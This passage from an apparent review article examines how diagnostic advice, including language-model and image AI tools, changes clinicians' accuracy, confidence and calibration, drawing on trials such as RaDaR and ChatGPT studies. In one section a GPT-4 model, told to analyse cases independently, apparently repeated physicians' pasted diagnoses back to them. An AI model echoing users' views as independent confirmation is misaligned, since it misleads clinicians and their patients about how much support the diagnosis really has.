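- *Failure to fall*: the advice makes clinicians less accurate, but their confidence stays where it was.

Average confidence can stay the same even when a wrong suggestion changes clinicians' diagnoses and their individual confidence. Suppose ten clinicians see the same patient, and each is 60% sure of a diagnosis. Six are right, so as a group they are well calibrated. They then all see the same wrong suggestion. The four who were wrong had already chosen that diagnosis, and their confidence rises to 75%. Two of the others switch to it and stay at 60%. The remaining four keep the right diagnosis, but the disagreement lowers their confidence to 45%. Average confidence is still 60%, but only four clinicians are now right, so the group is overconfident.

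A researcher who measured only final confidence, with and without the suggestion, would find 60% both times and report that confidence failed to fall. That would be true of the group, which is now overconfident by 20 points, but the researcher would miss the four clinicians who became 15 points more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

To show that confidence does not fall when wrong advice lowers accuracy, a study needs to measure only accuracy and final confidence, with and without the wrong advice. The autism study measured both, and its results suggest this effect, but they are based on ten decisions. The referral-letter experiment could have shown it, but the wrong suggestions did not reduce accuracy, so there was no reason for confidence to fall. In the experiment with GPs and skin lesions, accuracy fell and confidence rose rather than just failing to fall, but the average combines GPs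 who were already wrong with those who switched to the wrong answer.

To show that switching diagnoses makes clinicians surer, researchers need to compare their confidence in the new diagnosis with their earlier confidence in the old one. The autism study did not record first opinions, so even the four trainee decisions may not have been switches. The COPD experiment did not record earlier confidence either, but participants who knowingly deferred to the AI had low confidence in their decisions. This is weak evidence that switching does not usually make people surer, at least when they realise they are doing it.

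To show confirmation, researchers need ratings from before and after the suggestion, and a comparison group without one. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) came closest to this design, in experiments with family physicians in England. In one, 248 physicians read a short description of a patient with chest pain or constipation, gave a first diagnosis and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. They could then ask for up to seven further facts, which the researchers had designed to be uninformative, before rating their certainty in the first diagnosis again. Each physician did one case without help and then one with a list of 12 possible diagnoses, which usually included their own.

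The researchers then repeated the experiment with new physicians and removed from each list the diagnosis that most people gave first. They compared only physicians who had given that diagnosis.

| | No list | List with the physician's diagnosis | List without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average rise in certainty (0–10 scale)** | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| **Changed their diagnosis** | 18.0% | 9.4% | 18.9% |

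Certainty rose most when physicians found their own diagnosis on the list, as expected if they took the list as confirmation. But the extra rise was only about a quarter of a point, and the difference between the two kinds of list was not statistically significant (*p* = .12). The extra rise may also have been justified, since by the agreement calculation, finding one's diagnosis on a long list warrants a small increase in confidence.

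The effect on whether physicians changed their diagnosis was clearer. They changed it half as often when the list included their initial diagnosis as when it did not, a significant difference. Across physicians in the original experiment, each extra point of initial certainty was associated with about 8% fewer requests for further facts and about a third lower odds of changing the diagnosis. A quarter of a point of certainty would therefore account for only a small part of the difference. Seeing their own diagnosis on the list may have made physicians less willing to reconsider it without making them feel much surer. But the physicians who saw it were also the only ones working on their second case, so practice or fatigue may explain some of the difference.

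Suggestions don't always increase certainty. An earlier experiment by Kourtidis and colleagues, with 194 physicians, used longer lists of 18 or 23 diagnoses, followed by ambiguous new findings. Certainty in the first diagnosis fell by 0.99 points with a list and 0.72 without one, but the difference was again not significant. Some physicians complained that the lists were long and confusing.

These experiments cannot show whether the physicians became more confident in wrong diagnoses, because the cases had no verified answer. The researchers wrote each case to suggest a particular disease, then added facts intended to be inconclusive. Repeating the experiments with verified diagnoses and a varied case order could test whether agreement makes clinicians too confident in their wrong diagnoses.

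## Randomised trials of language-model assistance

The experiments with written cases had either too few wrong suggestions to measure confidence well or no verified diagnoses to check it against. Trials of language models can avoid both problems, because the cases can come from patients with confirmed diagnoses and the models make many mistakes. But few of these trials asked clinicians how sure they were. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, scored the reasoning of physicians who had access to GPT-4, and several later trials used similar measures. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, cite a review in which confidence was among the least often assessed outcomes.

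### The RaDaR trial

The trial of RaDaR, the language model for rare diseases, is the most informative because physicians in both arms rated their confidence after every case. Chen and colleagues randomised 84 neurologists, internists and paediatricians from 28 hospitals, and 76 finished. Each physician received five real cases from a Beijing hospital, cut off just before the diagnosis or the decisive test. They diagnosed the cases first unaided and then with help. Forty could search the internet but not use a language model, while the other 36 could search the internet and use RaDaR, which reasons through the case notes and lists possible diseases.

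The design rules out some simple explanations for a difference in confidence. Physicians in both arms saw every case twice, so a second look can't explain it. The researchers randomised physicians in pairs and gave both members of a pair the same five cases, which kept difficulty similar in the two arms. Both arms took just under four minutes per case, so RaDaR's users did not become surer by studying the cases longer.

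In a randomised trial of RaDaR, physicians in the two arms correctly diagnosed 11.5% and 13.3% of cases without help. Accuracy rose to 28.0% with the internet alone and 49.4% with RaDaR. Calibration error was higher with RaDaR (0.48) than with the internet (0.39; *p* = .02). Physicians rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 27.1% of wrong diagnoses with the internet and 65.9% with RaDaR. Confidence in correct diagnoses was similarly high in both arms. Chen and colleagues conclude that better accuracy may come with a "calibration trade-off".

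### What the calibration error shows

The reported rise of 0.09 in calibration error is poor evidence of a trade-off, because the higher accuracy alone would have produced about the same rise. The error is measured as the mean absolute difference, which by the earlier calculation would differ by 0.10 between the arms even if both were perfectly calibrated.

The 0.48 does reveal something about discrimination, though. If *p* is the share of diagnoses that are right, then

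mean absolute difference = *p* × (1 − mean confidence when right) + (1 − *p*) × mean confidence when wrong

When *p* is one half, this simplifies to one half minus half the difference between the two confidences. The physicians with RaDaR were right almost exactly half the time, so a score of 0.48 means they were only about 4 or 5 points surer of their right diagnoses than of their wrong ones, on a 100-point scale. Their average confidence hardly affects the score, which would have been about 0.48 whether they averaged 60% or 80%, as long as the difference stayed the same.

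For the physicians with only the internet, who were right much less often, the calculation also requires their confidence when they were right. If we assume that physicians in both arms rated their confidence in correct diagnoses at an average of 4 out of 5, or 75% after the usual rescaling, the rest can be calculated from the published figures.

| | Internet only | Internet and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
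| **Share right** | 28% | 49% |
| **Confidence when right (assumed)** | 75% | 75% |
| **Confidence when wrong (estimated)** | 44% | 70% |
| **Average confidence (estimated)** | 53% | 73% |
| **Average gap (estimated)** | 25 points | 23 points |
| **Discrimination (estimated)** | 31 points | 5 points |

On these estimates, physicians were about equally overconfident with and without RaDaR, because confidence rose by 20 points and accuracy by 21. But with RaDaR, their confidence was worse at distinguishing correct diagnoses from incorrect ones. Low confidence hardly indicated that a diagnosis might be wrong, whereas it was a useful warning when physicians had only the internet.

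The estimate for discrimination is more secure than the one for overconfidence. Chen and colleagues say they rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 but do not say how. If they divided by 5 instead of subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, a rating of 4 becomes 80% and the average gap is 28 points in both arms. The average gap is more sensitive to the assumption that the two arms were equally sure of their right diagnoses. If RaDaR's users gave their right diagnoses an average rating of 4.5 and the other physicians gave theirs an average of 4, RaDaR's users would be about 11 points more overconfident. Any such figure also treats the ratings as probabilities, although the physicians never stated probabilities.

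Discrimination in the RaDaR arm would still be about 5 points under any of these assumptions, although with 36 physicians the true figure could be twice that or zero. Better accuracy is also unlikely to explain the fall, because an easier task usually makes discrimination look better.

### Errors made with high confidence

The 65.9% and 27.1% figures suggest the same conclusion, but they come from different sets of cases. As with the doctor who saw twenty patients, RaDaR may simply have corrected the errors physicians were unsure about.

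Counting the confident errors as a share of all cases tests this explanation. The percentages correspond to 39 of the 144 wrong diagnoses in the internet arm and 60 of the 91 in the RaDaR arm. Confident errors therefore made up 19.5% of the 200 cases in the internet arm and 33.3% of the 180 in the RaDaR arm. This share could not have risen if RaDaR had only corrected errors.

| Per 100 cases | Right | Wrong, confidence 4 or 5 | Wrong, confidence 1 to 3 |
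|---|---|---|---|
| **Internet only** | 28 | 20 | 53 |
| **Internet and RaDaR** | 49 | 33 | 17 |

With RaDaR, clinicians made about 35 fewer unsure errors per 100 cases, 21 more correct diagnoses and 14 more confident errors. RaDaR therefore added about two confident errors for every three correct diagnoses. This is the strongest evidence in these trials that a diagnostic tool can make clinicians surer of wrong answers, and it needs no rescaling.

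The 14-point rise is still one exploratory result. If all the answers were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 5 to 23 points. But each physician gave five ratings, and some people rate everything highly, so the real interval is wider. If ratings from the same physician were strongly correlated, it could include zero. More physicians also dropped out of the RaDaR arm (about six of the planned 42) than out of the other (about two of 42).

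The scoring may also matter. According to the methods section, a case was scored as right if the physician's final diagnosis was correct, but according to a figure caption, the correct diagnosis only had to be on the physician's list of possible diagnoses. Under the second rule, a physician could be unsure of her first choice and still be marked right because of her third. This would reduce the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, perhaps more in the RaDaR arm, where physicians had a ready-made list to copy. The scoring would not explain why physicians were so often sure when their list didn't include the right disease.

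One plausible explanation is that physicians can more easily recognise when a web search has failed than when RaDaR has. A physician who searches the web for an unusual combination of symptoms and finds nothing convincing knows that she has not solved the case. RaDaR almost always lists some diseases, with an argument for each. In tests on records from the hospital that supplied the trial's cases, the right disease was among its top five for 67% of patients. For the other third, physicians would have seen an equally orderly list without the right disease. On their own, physicians were right in only about one case in eight, so they had little knowledge to help them tell the two kinds of list apart.

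If that is what happened, the physicians were right to follow RaDaR and to become somewhat more confident. Their mistake was rating their confidence 4 or 5 when about half of their final diagnoses were wrong. A well-calibrated physician might have said "about 50%" every time. Her confidence would not have distinguished correct diagnoses from wrong ones either, but it would have been low enough to give her a reason to order a confirmatory test in every case. Checking this explanation would require knowing how many of the 60 confident errors were diseases RaDaR had suggested, and how many the physicians had named before using it.

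### Students with ChatGPT

Roemer and colleagues randomised 68 medical students in Marburg to diagnose three written rheumatology cases with or without ChatGPT-4o. Both groups diagnosed each case with access to websites and books. The ChatGPT group then entered the case into ChatGPT, which gave five diagnoses, each with a likelihood and a short explanation, and answered again. The students rated their confidence in their leading diagnosis from 0 to 10.

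| | Control group | ChatGPT group, before | ChatGPT group, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average confidence (0–10)** | 6.1 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| **Share right** | 32% | about 46% | 77.5% |
| **Average gap** | 28 points | 6 points | −7 points |

Confidence rose with ChatGPT, but accuracy rose more, so the students ended up slightly underconfident. However, the comparison with the control group makes ChatGPT look better for calibration than it was. The two groups' gaps between confidence and accuracy already differed by 22 points before anyone used ChatGPT, when both groups had done the same task with the same resources. This difference may have been due to chance, but students who knew they would soon get help may also have been less confident in an answer they expected to revise. The change within the ChatGPT group, from 6 points overconfident to 7 points underconfident, is a fairer measure. Some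 of that change may come from considering the case a second time, and unlike the RaDaR trial, this one had no control group that did so.

Discrimination fell, as it did in the RaDaR trial. In the control group, each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of being right by about 2.4. In the ChatGPT group, it multiplied them by about 1.6 before students used the model and by 1.03 afterwards, which means almost no relation. Roemer and colleagues did not report confidence in wrong diagnoses separately, but if confidence was unrelated to accuracy, it must have averaged close to 7 for both right and wrong diagnoses.

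This result depends heavily on one patient, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis whom ChatGPT usually diagnosed with juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which by definition begins in childhood. The published percentages imply that 28 of ChatGPT's 29 wrong first suggestions in the whole trial were about her. Before using ChatGPT, 25 of the 34 students diagnosed her correctly. Afterwards 18 did, and the number who chose juvenile arthritis rose from one to 13. Her case accounts for 16 of the group's 23 final errors.

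The average gap of −7 points therefore probably combines two opposite errors. The students were right about the woman with rheumatoid arthritis 53% of the time and about the other two patients 90% of the time. If their confidence was about 7 out of 10 for each patient, they were overconfident by 17 points about her and underconfident by 20 points about the others. An average over three cases can't show whether ChatGPT made students well calibrated, because the average depends on how many of those cases ChatGPT handles badly.

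The trial reported over-reliance in 8 of the 29 times that ChatGPT was wrong, which seems low given that there were 13 students whose final diagnosis was juvenile arthritis. The figure may include only students who gave up a correct diagnosis. Two students asked ChatGPT about the age limit for juvenile arthritis, which they could check against the case, and both kept their correct diagnosis. The physicians in the RaDaR trial would often have lacked a fact like this to check, because they may never have seen the diseases involved.

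### Similar confidence at different accuracy

The two trials had similar results for discrimination but different results for overconfidence. With a model's help, the physicians were about 73% confident on average, by the estimate above, and were right 49% of the time, while the students were 70% confident and were right 77.5% of the time. The two scales are not strictly comparable, and the physicians and students differed in many other ways. Still, the figures fit the idea that a language model makes its users fairly confident whether or not the cases are within its abilities. Users would then look overconfident when the model does badly and underconfident when it does well.

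According to RheumNow, another study, by Knitza and colleagues, found that physicians were more confident than their accuracy justified in every setting tested, and that their confidence rose further after they used an AI assistant called Prof. Valmed. The researchers suggest that such support may raise confidence "more readily than correctness". They also found substantial over-reliance on the tool and little under-reliance. Knitza is also the senior author of the student trial, so different approaches to measuring confidence are unlikely to explain why the two results differ. The students' large gain in accuracy on two textbook cases may be the exception.

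### Confidence at the end of the session

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US physicians a customised version of GPT-4 that produced its own diagnoses, compared them with the physician's and commented on the differences. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources. The group that saw the model's opinion first scored 85%, and the group that gave their own first scored 82%. The researchers asked about confidence only in a closing survey.

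In the two groups, 96% and 97% of physicians agreed that seeing the model's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses. These figures don't show whether the added confidence was justified. When physicians made their own assessment before seeing the model's, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Because the survey came at the end of the session, it can't show whether physicians also became more confident in those 12 cases.

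Some of the extra confidence may not have been justified. When the model went second, physicians pasted in their own answers along with the case. The researchers had told the model to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it apparently did not. In a sample of 29 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time. When the model had not seen any physician's answers, its list included all three diagnoses that physicians had given for the same case only 3% of the time.

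Agreement was therefore much weaker evidence when the model went second, because the model was partly repeating what the physician had told it. A physician who understood this would have gained less confidence from the agreement. The survey gives no sign that physicians did, but it asked whether confidence had increased, not by how much, so it would probably have missed the difference. In practice, a doctor could easily get her own opinion back in the same way if she types "I think this is a flare-up of colitis, do you agree?"

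### Trials that measured errors but not confidence

Automation bias trials with planted errors would be ideal for measuring confidence, because the researchers know which suggestions are wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered the critical evaluation of AI output. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

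Physicians who received only unaltered recommendations chose the right leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received recommendations with errors in three of the six cases. The adjusted difference across all six cases was 18 points. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the three cases that contained them, accuracy in those cases must have fallen by about 37 points. The effect on physicians who read the flawed advice was probably larger still, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

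The trial's registration, Akhtar and colleagues' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), lists a reasoning score and a final-diagnosis score as outcomes, but no measure of confidence. If the physicians' confidence stayed the same while their accuracy fell, the average gap between the two grew by 18 points. If the flawed recommendations made them uneasy, it grew less. These possibilities call for different remedies. Encouraging an uneasy physician to seek a second opinion might help, but a physician who is sure needs some outside signal that the advice is wrong.

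*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested such a signal with 72 AI-trained physicians. Three of the ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations again contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light that rated each recommendation using the judgments of three other language models. That group's reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher. Because the traffic light varied by case, it could in principle restore some of the discrimination that physicians lost with RaDaR. The reasoning score alone doesn't establish whether physicians' confidence followed the traffic light.

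Features that clinicians treat as signs of accuracy, such as citations, can also mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found that physicians became more accurate with a model that cited its sources, but resisted its wrong answers far less often when a citation seemed to support them.

### A trial with hidden suggestions

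The Spanish trial of a real-time assistant in simulated consultations did not measure doctors' confidence in their diagnoses either. Cusacovich and colleagues asked the 13 family doctors only how useful and satisfactory the assistant was, and both ratings averaged about 4.4 out of 5. After adjustment, the doctors' top three diagnoses included the right one in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it. As described earlier, doctors' diagnoses matched the assistant's wrong suggestions more often when they could see them, a possible sign of over-reliance, but this estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval for the difference from −3 to 37 percentage points.

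Another possible sign of over-reliance is that doctors did about 8 points worse with the assistant on the easiest quarter of cases, though they did 44 points better on the hardest. Some of this contrast arises because Cusacovich and colleagues measured a case's difficulty by how often doctors without the assistant got it wrong. Unassisted doctors had therefore done very well on the easiest cases, perhaps partly by luck, which left little room for the assistant to improve the results. On the hardest cases they had done badly, perhaps partly by bad luck, which left much more room.

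The trial's design would nevertheless suit a study of false confirmation better than those of the other trials. In 19 consultations, a doctor's leading diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion that stayed hidden, and in 29 it matched a wrong suggestion shown on the screen. If the doctors had rated their confidence, researchers could have compared how sure they were of these wrong diagnoses with and without seeing a matching suggestion.

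They would also have needed to record each doctor's provisional diagnosis and confidence before the first suggestion appeared, to tell which doctors took the wrong diagnosis from the screen and which had already reached it.

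## Experiments with medical images

In a written case, somebody has already noticed and described the findings, and the clinician reasons from them to a disease. A clinician who reads an image has to notice the findings first. A radiologist who overlooks a faint shadow on a scan may feel quite sure that the scan is normal. Software can mark the shadow so that she can look again and judge it for herself. Because the software analyses the image directly, rather than relying on typed findings that the clinician has noticed, its errors should overlap less with hers, except on images that are hard for both.

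Image experiments also suit the study of calibration. The reader usually chooses between a few answers and often needs less than a minute per image, so one person can judge dozens of them. Chance therefore affects the results less than it does with three or five written cases.

### Surer when right, or simply surer

In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, eleven consultant radiologists looked at MRI scans made without an injected contrast agent and predicted whether any tumour would light up on a scan made with one. Each radiologist judged 100 scans and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Later the same week they judged the scans again, with an AI model's prediction beside each one. Average confidence rose from 7.09 to 7.61 for right answers and fell from 6.39 to 6.12 for wrong ones. The difference between the two, a simple measure of discrimination, grew from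 0.7 points to 1.5.

Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, had ten radiology residents classify mammograms of 223 breasts and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The residents used BI-RADS, here a five-step scale from a normal breast to a high suspicion of cancer. Four weeks later, they saw the same images along with their first answers and the output of an AI program. They changed their classification in 9.7% of the 2,230 readings and their confidence in 19.2%, raising it in 372 readings and lowering it in 57.

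| | Brain tumour study | Mammography study |
|---|---|---|
| **Readers** | 11 consultants | 10 residents with 3–12 months of breast imaging |
| **Reading with AI** | Same week | Four weeks later, with first answers on display |
| **Average confidence** | 6.88 → 7.23 (out of 10) | 3.95 → 4.16 (out of 5) |
| **Share right** | 70% → 74% | 47% → 48% (exact match with experts) |

Average confidence rose in both studies, by about 4% of the scale in the first and 5% in the second. Only the brain tumour study compared confidence in right and wrong answers, so the residents may also have become better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The studies differ more clearly in accuracy, which rose among the radiologists but hardly at all among the residents.

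Part of the explanation may be how often the AI disagreed with the reader. The agreement statistics in the brain tumour study imply that the radiologists and the model initially disagreed about roughly a third of the scans. Suppose a reader is right 70% of the time and never changes her answer. Suppose also that the model errs independently of her and is right 82% of the time, as this one was. The model then agrees with 82% of her right answers and only 18% of her wrong ones. If she becomes surer after agreement and less sure after disagreement, as a calibrated reader would, her confidence will usually rise when she is right and fall when she is wrong.

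The residents had fewer reasons to lose confidence. They had classed 68% of the breasts as normal or benign, and the AI reported no findings in 65% of readings, so it mostly reassured them. Some of that reassurance was probably justified, because a report of no findings suggests that there is no cancer. But it can't help a resident choose between "normal" and "benign", which are separate categories on the scale. A resident could be right to feel surer that the patient needed no biopsy and still have chosen the wrong category.

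Showing the residents their first answers may also have affected their confidence ratings. A resident who sees that she rated her confidence 4, and that the AI agrees with her, has a reason to raise it to 5. The radiologists apparently rated each scan afresh. In 271 of the 325 readings where only confidence changed, the residents gave as their reason that they trusted the AI over their first judgment. Cîrlig and colleagues suggest this may be a sign of passive reassurance. But the form offered only two other reasons, an overlooked finding and "other or unclear", so a resident whose view the AI had confirmed had no accurate option to choose.

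Neither study included a second reading without AI, so some of the extra confidence may come from seeing the images twice. A second look alone seems less likely to explain why the radiologists' discrimination doubled.

Whether those radiologists were overconfident depends on how one converts their ratings to probabilities. The researchers treat each point as ten percentage points, so 6.88 means about 69%, almost exactly the share of scans the radiologists got right. But someone choosing between two answers should think the chosen one at least 50% likely. If the lowest rating means 50% and the highest 100%, then 6.88 means 83%, and the radiologists were overconfident by 13 percentage points without the model and by 10 with it. The improvement in discrimination doesn't depend on the conversion.

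### Written explanations and medical training

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, varied what participants saw with the AI's answer. The participants were 623 laypeople, who had to tell melanoma from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians, who had the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. Each person judged 12 images. Some saw only the AI's prediction and its stated confidence, while others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

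Written explanations made laypeople follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points with a written explanation and by 8.6 with the prediction alone. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 points with a written explanation and by 14.6 with the prediction alone. Laypeople also gained more from poor written explanations of right answers than from equally poor heat maps or sets of similar images. This would be expected if people believe what is easy to understand.

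Written explanations also weakened the link between laypeople's confidence and their accuracy when the AI was wrong. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that laypeople were more confident in their wrong answers when a language model helped them.

The physicians' first diagnosis was right for only 11.5% of images without AI and for about 33% with it. The prediction alone helped them most and the written explanation least, though the difference could be due to chance. Their confidence rose significantly only with heat maps and written explanations, by about three points out of a hundred. Physicians who are right 11.5% of the time are almost certainly overconfident. Because AI raised their accuracy much more than their confidence, it probably brought the two much closer together.

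Xu and colleagues also found that the correlation between physicians' confidence and accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written explanations. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) takes this to mean that physicians had a better sense of when to be confident, but the statistics don't support that interpretation. A correlation of 0.49 with the reported *p*-value of .010 implies about 26 data points, whereas the physicians made over 400 diagnoses with written explanations, so the researchers seem to have used one point per physician. If so, the result shows that more accurate physicians also tended to be more confident, but not that any of them could tell their own right diagnoses from their wrong ones.

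In an earlier experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) compared a conventional AI system with one whose explanations closely resembled clinicians' own. Clinicians were significantly more confident with the explanations but only slightly more accurate, and the difference in accuracy was not significant.

The main claim about training is that physicians, unlike laypeople, lost almost no accuracy when the AI was wrong. However, the physicians were right about only one image in nine, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have been misled, but her measured accuracy would not have changed.

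To account for the difficulty of the task, Xu and colleagues also gave it to 320 medical students. They classified a larger share of the students than of the physicians as "deferential", meaning that the person got every image wrong that the AI got wrong. Each person saw only two or three such images, so a physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would still have roughly a three-in-four chance of being classified as deferential. Students who know less dermatology would be classified this way more often even if they deferred no more. The difference by training may well be real, but this measure exaggerates how much it reflects deference.

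The same measure gives a fairer test of order, because half of each group saw the AI's answer before judging the image and half saw it after. Among physicians with written explanations, the deferential share was 19 points higher when the AI came first, but with only about 19 physicians in each of these two groups, that is a difference of three or four people. Among laypeople, the difference averaged 8.4 points and was not statistically significant. Order made no clear difference to final accuracy, once everyone had judged each image both with and without the AI. The direction of these differences fits the theory that people anchor on the first answer they see, but the evidence for physicians is much weaker than the publicity suggests.

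### Wrong advice about ears

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, provide better evidence on wrong advice, because their participants were more accurate without advice and so their accuracy had more room to fall. In Sweden, 181 primary care doctors and 78 medical students looked at 21 photographs of eardrums. They had 30 seconds to decide whether each ear was normal, acutely infected or had fluid behind the eardrum, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Straight afterwards they saw the photographs again with probabilities that one of the researchers had made up but that were presented as an AI's. The highest probability was on the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and on a wrong one for three.

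When the advice was right, accuracy rose from 67% to 83% and confidence rose from 4.0 to 4.3. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell from 41% to 25%, but confidence stayed at 3.2. Confidence also seemed not to fall in the autism study, but that finding was based on ten decisions, while this one is based on 777.

The participants seem to have recognized the harder photographs, because even before they saw the advice, they were less sure about the three on which it would be wrong. But their average confidence didn't fall when the wrong advice made their answers even less accurate. Some participants may also have become more confident while others became less so, leaving the average steady, as in the earlier example of ten clinicians.

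In the published counts, participants started with the right diagnosis in 322 of the 777 decisions and abandoned it in 174 of those 322 (54%). Wrong advice accounts for most of these changes, but some would have happened anyway. When the AI supported a right diagnosis, participants still abandoned it 9% of the time, perhaps because they saw the photograph differently on a second look. Of the 585 final errors on these three photographs, 411 came from participants whose first diagnosis was also wrong.

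Hedman and colleagues' figures contradict their claim that wrong suggestions did not mislead the most experienced doctors. Among doctors with at least 11 years of practice, accuracy on the three photographs fell from 56% to 36%, slightly more than in the other groups, while confidence fell only from 3.3 to 3.2. The sample of 34 such doctors and three photographs is too small to show that experience made the effect worse, but there is no sign that it protected them.

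### Right advice about chest X-rays

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant reviewed eight chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis, which was always correct, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers varied whether arrows pointed to the abnormality and whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or an experienced radiologist.

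Neither feature had a strong effect on confidence across the whole group. Arrows raised the accuracy of the non-radiologists by 5.7 points but changed their confidence by no more than 0.1. Everyone received advice on every X-ray, so the experiment can only compare forms of advice and can't show whether correct advice itself changes confidence.

The one clear exception was that radiologists were 0.32 points more confident when the advice carried the AI label, although they were not significantly more accurate. Gaube and colleagues suggest that radiologists may expect an AI to examine an image differently from a colleague, which would make its agreement more valuable. This reasoning would be sound if the AI were less likely than a colleague to make the same errors as the radiologist, but the participants had no way to check this.

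### Calibration during and after AI use

*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the benefits of AI last after the AI is removed. The researchers taught 576 medical trainees to judge from CT scans whether a spot on the lung was cancer. In the first experiment, 336 trainees attended a workshop on ten example cases and then took a test of 30 scans. They had AI in the workshop, the test, both or neither. The AI was correct on 25 of the 30 scans. In the second experiment, the researchers measured calibration on the last 15 scans, which all 240 trainees judged without AI.

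The researchers converted each trainee's confidence ratings to a scale from 50% to 100%, then took the absolute difference between the trainee's average confidence and accuracy. Even a perfectly calibrated trainee would show some difference by chance, so the last column gives the approximate difference expected for such a trainee with the same accuracy.

| | Share right | Average gap (points) | Gap from chance alone |
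|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment: no AI** | 67.8% | 13.6 | 7 |
| **AI in workshop only** | 71.0% | 10.2 | 7 |
| **AI in test only** | 75.5% | 7.6 | 6 |
| **AI in both** | 81.3% | 6.2 | 6 |
| **Second experiment: no AI** | 77.8% | 9.3 | 9 |
| **AI for the first 15 scans** | 87.7% | 6.6 | 7 |
| **AI in workshop, with fewer details** | 82.4% | 9.6 | 8 |

Trainees' gaps were close to the minimum that chance allows while they had AI. Some of the benefit lasted after they stopped using it. Trainees who used AI in the workshop but not on the test had a smaller gap than those who never used it (10.2 points against 13.6), and chance explains almost none of that difference.

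The second experiment is less convincing. Trainees whose AI was removed after 15 scans had a gap 2.7 points smaller than those who never had it, a statistically significant difference. But they were also more accurate, and higher accuracy leaves less room for random variation, which alone would account for about 2 of the 2.7 points. Practice with the AI clearly improved their diagnoses, but the smaller gap isn't enough to conclude that they also got better at judging their own diagnoses.

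He and colleagues scored trainees by adding their confidence rating, from 1 to 10, for each right diagnosis and subtracting it for each wrong one. Trainees who had AI only during the test averaged 137 points over 30 scans. Given that score, their accuracy and their calibration gap, they must have been at least 2.8 points more confident in right diagnoses than in wrong ones. For trainees without AI, the minimum was 0.5 points. Because both figures are minimums, they suggest but don't prove that AI improved discrimination, as it did for the radiologists with brain scans.

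### Conditions for better and worse calibration

In the skin and ear experiments, confidence changed much less than accuracy. In the brain tumour study the two rose about equally, and in the mammography study confidence rose more than accuracy. The figures below are in percentage points, with confidence measured as a percentage of the full length of its scale.

| | Change in confidence | Change in share right |
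|---|---|---|
| **Brain tumours** | +4 | +5 |
| **Mammograms** | +5 | +1 |
| **Skin, laypeople** | +2 | +6 |
| **Skin, physicians with written explanations** | +4 | +18 |
| **Ears, right advice** | +6 | +16 |
| **Ears, wrong advice** | 0 | −16 |

In the skin and ear experiments, whether AI improved average calibration depended mainly on whether its advice was correct for the images shown. Confidence was often too high already, so calibration improved when correct advice raised accuracy and worsened when incorrect advice lowered accuracy without changing confidence.

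Findings on expertise are mixed. In the brain tumour study, more experienced radiologists were more confident but not reliably more accurate when they worked alone. With the model's help, experience was associated with both greater confidence and greater accuracy, though the study had only eleven radiologists. Experienced doctors in the ear study showed no such benefit. Years in practice may matter less than how well readers judge their own work. In Martin's chest X-ray data, readers who judged their own work better gained more from AI.

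Explanations were associated with worse calibration among laypeople when the AI was wrong. The evidence among physicians is mildly favourable, but it comes from comparing physicians with each other, not from comparing each physician's right and wrong diagnoses.

In the dermatology study, clinicians' deference to the AI depended on whether they saw its answer before or after making their own judgment. Nobody has shown that this order affects confidence. Readers in the brain tumour, mammography and ear studies all judged every image without help before they saw the AI's answer. If seeing the answer first weakens independent judgment, results may be less favourable in clinics where the software's marks appear as soon as the image opens.

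None of these experiments tested feedback on whether each answer was right. The closest was the lung workshop, where trainees could compare example scans with the AI's assessment of them. Calibration improved when the AI displayed the spot, the probability of cancer and a set of measurements, but not when it displayed only the spot and the probability. The two displays were used in workshops from separate experiments with different tests, so the measurements may not explain the difference.

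## Deciding when to accept or override a suggestion

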